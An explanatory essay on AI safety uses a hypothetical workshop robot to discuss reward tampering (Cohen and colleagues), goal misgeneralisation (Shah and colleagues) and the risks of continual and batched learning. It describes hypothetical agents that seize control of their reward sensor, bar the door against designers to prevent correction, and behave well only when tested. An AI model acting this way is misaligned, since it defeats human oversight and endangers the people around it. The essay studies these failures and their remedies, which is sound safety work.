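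In the explanation in The Conversation, the agent has two theories about its rewards. They might match the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Every reward so far fits both theories. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward then matches the paper, so the agent drops the theory about the box and concentrates on what the camera sees. Cohen and colleagues conclude that no observation could have refuted the theory that people were satisfied by the act of sending the reward.

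The experiment can be worthwhile even if the agent thinks the camera theory is unlikely. Suppose the workshop robot has such a box, which normally shows 0.9, and 250 shifts of work ahead. If the box theory is right, the robot loses 0.05 points by testing with a piece of paper. If the camera theory is right, it can show the camera a 1 in each of the remaining 249 shifts and gain 24.9 points in total. It should run the test if it gives the camera theory a probability above about 0.2%.

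The agent then becomes dangerous to people because it can always increase the probability that the camera will keep registering a 1, much as the broom could always add another bucket. It can do so by spending more energy to protect the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays and human interference. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, the researchers conclude that such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

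This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

1. The agent plans over the long term and has to learn how its actions affect its reward. In Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen contrasts this with chess, where programmers can supply the rules. Nobody can supply a program for the real world.
2. It has no strong built-in preference for the theory its designers intended.
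3. It tests rival theories when a test risks little reward.
4. Its actions are varied enough to let it interfere with its reward and gain a great deal of power. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* points out that this is false of simple systems with restricted actions.
5. It would win a contest against people who tried to stop it.

Critics mostly dispute the assumption that the agent is still working out what to pursue. They argue that an agent this capable may already have a settled goal, such as red cubes, in which case it would regard the paper as useless and might even protect its goal from further changes. Similarly, someone who enjoys winning a video game may have no interest in points obtained by cheating. Defenders can reply that such a player isn't maximising the reward actually delivered, so the argument was never about that sort of agent.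 Both sides may be right about different machines, and the remaining disagreement is then over which kind training tends to produce. Turner's argument that reward is not the optimisation target raises the same question.

Designers can also try to make one of the assumptions false. An arm bolted to the floor may be unable to reach the camera. A myopic agent, which considers only immediate rewards, has much less reason to experiment. If the workshop robot gave the camera theory a 10% chance and counted only rewards from the current shift, it would lose 0.045 points on average by running the test and gain at most 0.01. Cohen and colleagues discuss myopia, imitation learning, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring what people want from their behaviour), but have concerns about all five.

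Stopping learning removes the robot's reason to run the experiment, because it couldn't use the result. But the designers would have to stop the robot from adapting through memory as well as through parameter changes, since a robot with fixed parameters could still remember that the reward had matched the paper. They would also have to stop the learning before the robot concludes that its reward follows the camera. If it reached that conclusion during training, fixing its parameters would preserve it.

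### Correct rewards and the wrong goal

Training can also leave a robot with mistakes that it can't correct once it has stopped learning. One is goal misgeneralisation. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines this as a failure in which a system's skills carry over to a new situation but its goal does not, even though the feedback in training was correct. The system must be capable of pursuing the intended goal in the new situation, but its behaviour must fit some other goal. The definition doesn't require the system to represent a goal internally.

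One of Shah and colleagues' main examples is the agent that followed a misleading partner through the coloured spheres. In training, following its partner had earned the same reward as finding the right order. With the misleading partner, the agent scored far worse than one that moved at random, even though it could observe its own past rewards and so had all the information it needed. They would have wanted the agent to follow its partner at first, notice the penalty for a wrong sphere, and then explore to find the right order.

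This intended behaviour is a form of learning after deployment. The agent's parameters could stay fixed, but it would have to remember the penalty and try something new in response. A ban on exploration or memory would have ruled out this behaviour. Allowing both was not enough, because the agent had never met a partner it should not follow. Its developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners.

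The workshop could have the same problem. Suppose the designers train a policy with a reward that correctly penalises injuries, in a hall where every worker wears a yellow vest. "Pause for people" and "pause for yellow vests" earn exactly the same reward there, and the robot happens to learn the rule about vests. It then starts work in a workshop where nobody wears one. Since it never pauses, it is now following plan B, with a 2% risk of injury on every shift. Over 250 shifts, the chance of at least one injury is

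$$1 - 0.98^{250} \approx 99.4\%.$$

The expected number of injuries is five. If the robot's parameters are fixed and it doesn't adapt from memory, the fifth injury is as likely as the first was, because what happens to workers doesn't change the robot's behaviour.

A robot that learned only from injuries would do better, but someone would have to get hurt first. Learning from near misses is more promising. Suppose a near miss happens in 20% of shifts, and the robot corrects itself completely after the first one. The chance that an injury happens before any near miss is 0.02 ÷ 0.22, or about 9%. That is a large improvement on 99.4%, but a supervisor could achieve it too by switching the robot off after the first near miss and sending it back for retraining. The improvement requires either the robot or a person to notice the near miss and act on it.

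A system can also misgeneralise from what it learns after deployment. In *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards*, Shah, Krakovna and colleagues (2022) describe a test in which Gopher, a language model, evaluated expressions such as x + y − 3. The prompt contained ten examples, each with two unknown values that the model had to ask about. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, it still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering. Its parameters hadn't changed, so it had picked up the unwanted habit from the prompt.

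### Whether agents should keep learning

Silver and Sutton want agents that learn throughout their working lives. They argue that imitating people can't take AI far beyond what people already know, and that agents will have to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field treats learning as a search for the solution to a task when it should treat it as adaptation. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that "all learning is continual".

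Silver and Sutton also argue for continued learning on safety grounds. A fixed system may not detect that its surroundings have changed, for example because hardware has failed or a pandemic has altered how people live. An agent that keeps learning could adjust. It might also notice that its behaviour is upsetting people and change that behaviour. In the workshop, the robot would learn from the first worker without a vest who jumped out of its way.

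In their second safety argument, Silver and Sutton propose that a neural network should calculate the reward from measurements of the world, and that people's feedback should keep adjusting the network. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then change how it combines them if the user is unhappy with the results. They suggest that this feedback could let people correct an agent that was making too many paperclips long before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people change a target when they see someone gaming it.

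They accept that perfect alignment is not guaranteed. They also expect continual learning to increase some risks, since agents that act on their own for long periods give people fewer chances to intervene, and agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

Byrnes agrees with much of their forecast but thinks the proposed reward would not make such agents safe. If every mixture of heart rate, sleep and steps would lead a powerful maximiser to do something terrible, such as forcing the user to exercise, then adjusting the reward through feedback only replaces one dangerous reward with another. He also argues that recognising distress is not enough, since a hunter can understand what an animal wants and still kill it.

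His other objection is about timing. Today, developers watch for bad behaviour, change the reward or the training, and try again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time, but it fails once an agent can predict the correction and plan around it. Suppose the robot maximises R2 over 250 shifts and is considering the gentler version of plan D. Plan A would earn 2,250 points. If the robot bars the door once and the designers then force it back to plan A, it earns 2,251. If it can prevent the correction, it earns 2,500. So the prospect of correction doesn't deter the robot from barring the door, and it gives the robot a reason to keep the designers away.

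Byrnes assumes that agents will learn continually, rather than concluding that they should stop. He points out that continual learning makes unfamiliar situations less of a problem, because a situation stops being unfamiliar once the agent has learned from it. The exceptions are irreversible actions and situations the agent deliberately avoids. He thinks a safe reward for such agents probably exists but that nobody has found it yet.

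Shah and colleagues provide some evidence about the irreversible cases. They ran an agent that earned a reward for chopping down trees in a small grid world and never stopped learning. Trees grew back faster when more were standing, so the best strategy was to leave some alone. The agent first became good at chopping and usually cut down every tree. After a long period with almost no reward, it learned to chop sustainably, and the trees recovered. When the researchers changed the rules so that a bare grid stayed bare, the agent still cut down every tree, and no later learning could bring them back. Damage to a worker's eyesight is more like this second case, because later learning can't undo it.

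The tree example supports both sides. Continual learning corrected the mistake, as Silver and Sutton would expect, but only where the damage was reversible. Their leading example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a mathematics program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with software that checks proofs. A failed proof hurts nobody, so AlphaProof's success is weak evidence about whether a robot should learn by trial and error next to a person. Shah and colleagues designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation, so the examples don't show how often it would happen in practice.

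### Updating in batches

Designers can update a robot after deployment without changing it every night. They can keep its parameters fixed while it works, record what happens, retrain a copy of the policy elsewhere, and install the copy only after testing it.

If the robot doesn't learn after deployment, any exploration takes place in a simulator or an empty room, away from the worker. The designers can also inspect the records before training on them. If the meter reading jumped on the day the drain valve opened, they can remove that shift's records, whereas a robot that learned continuously would already have been rewarded for the jump.

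If the designers retrain the robot every 50 shifts and let it work normally in between, the robot with the rule about vests will probably injure someone before the first update. The designers therefore also need to monitor it, as Shah and colleagues recommend, and stop it when something looks wrong.

The robot can help with this without learning anything. Shah and colleagues suggest training several models on the same data and deferring to people when the models disagree. If the designers trained five policies, some might learn to pause for vests and others to pause for people. The policies would then disagree about the first worker without a vest, and the robot could stop and ask. Suppose each policy had an 80% chance of learning the rule about vests. If these chances were independent, all five would learn it 33% of the time, leaving no disagreement to detect. The real figure could be much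 higher, because all five would train on the same pictures. Stopping at every disagreement might also leave the robot very little time to paint.

The new training data should include whatever the old data lacked, such as workers in blue overalls and a yellow vest hanging on a hook. Shah and colleagues found that wider experience can work. In one of their grid worlds, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained for only 25 steps at a time kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, because it had almost never been without monsters in training. An agent trained for 100 steps at a time learned to go back to the apples. But designers have to anticipate the relevant differences or discover them once the robot is in the workshop, and many things never vary in training.

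Retesting has to cover the old situations as well as the new one, since an update that trains the robot on blue overalls could make it less reliable with vests. The designers could run the final trial in the real workshop with water in the tank, so that a mistake would at worst wet someone's jacket. If the updated policy still had a 2% chance per shift of spraying someone, 150 trial shifts would have a 95% chance of revealing the problem. The designers could then install the update on one robot before the others and keep the old version in case they need to restore it.

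As with a robot that keeps resubmitting rejected plans, repeated attempts weaken the trial. If the designers try 15 versions that each have a 2% risk of spraying someone per shift, there is about a 52% chance that at least one will get through 150 shifts without spraying anyone. The designers would need to find out why a version failed before training the next one, and to run a longer trial after repeated failures.

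Batched updates are slower than continual learning, and for a painting robot the delay may mean no more than a few days of work by hand. Batched updates are much less reliable for an agent that knows when people are testing it. Shah and colleagues describe an AI that pursues the wrong goal but behaves exactly as its designers intend during training, because it expects them to shut it down otherwise. Such an AI could pass every retest. Similarly, a painting robot that could tell water from paint might pause for people only during the trial.
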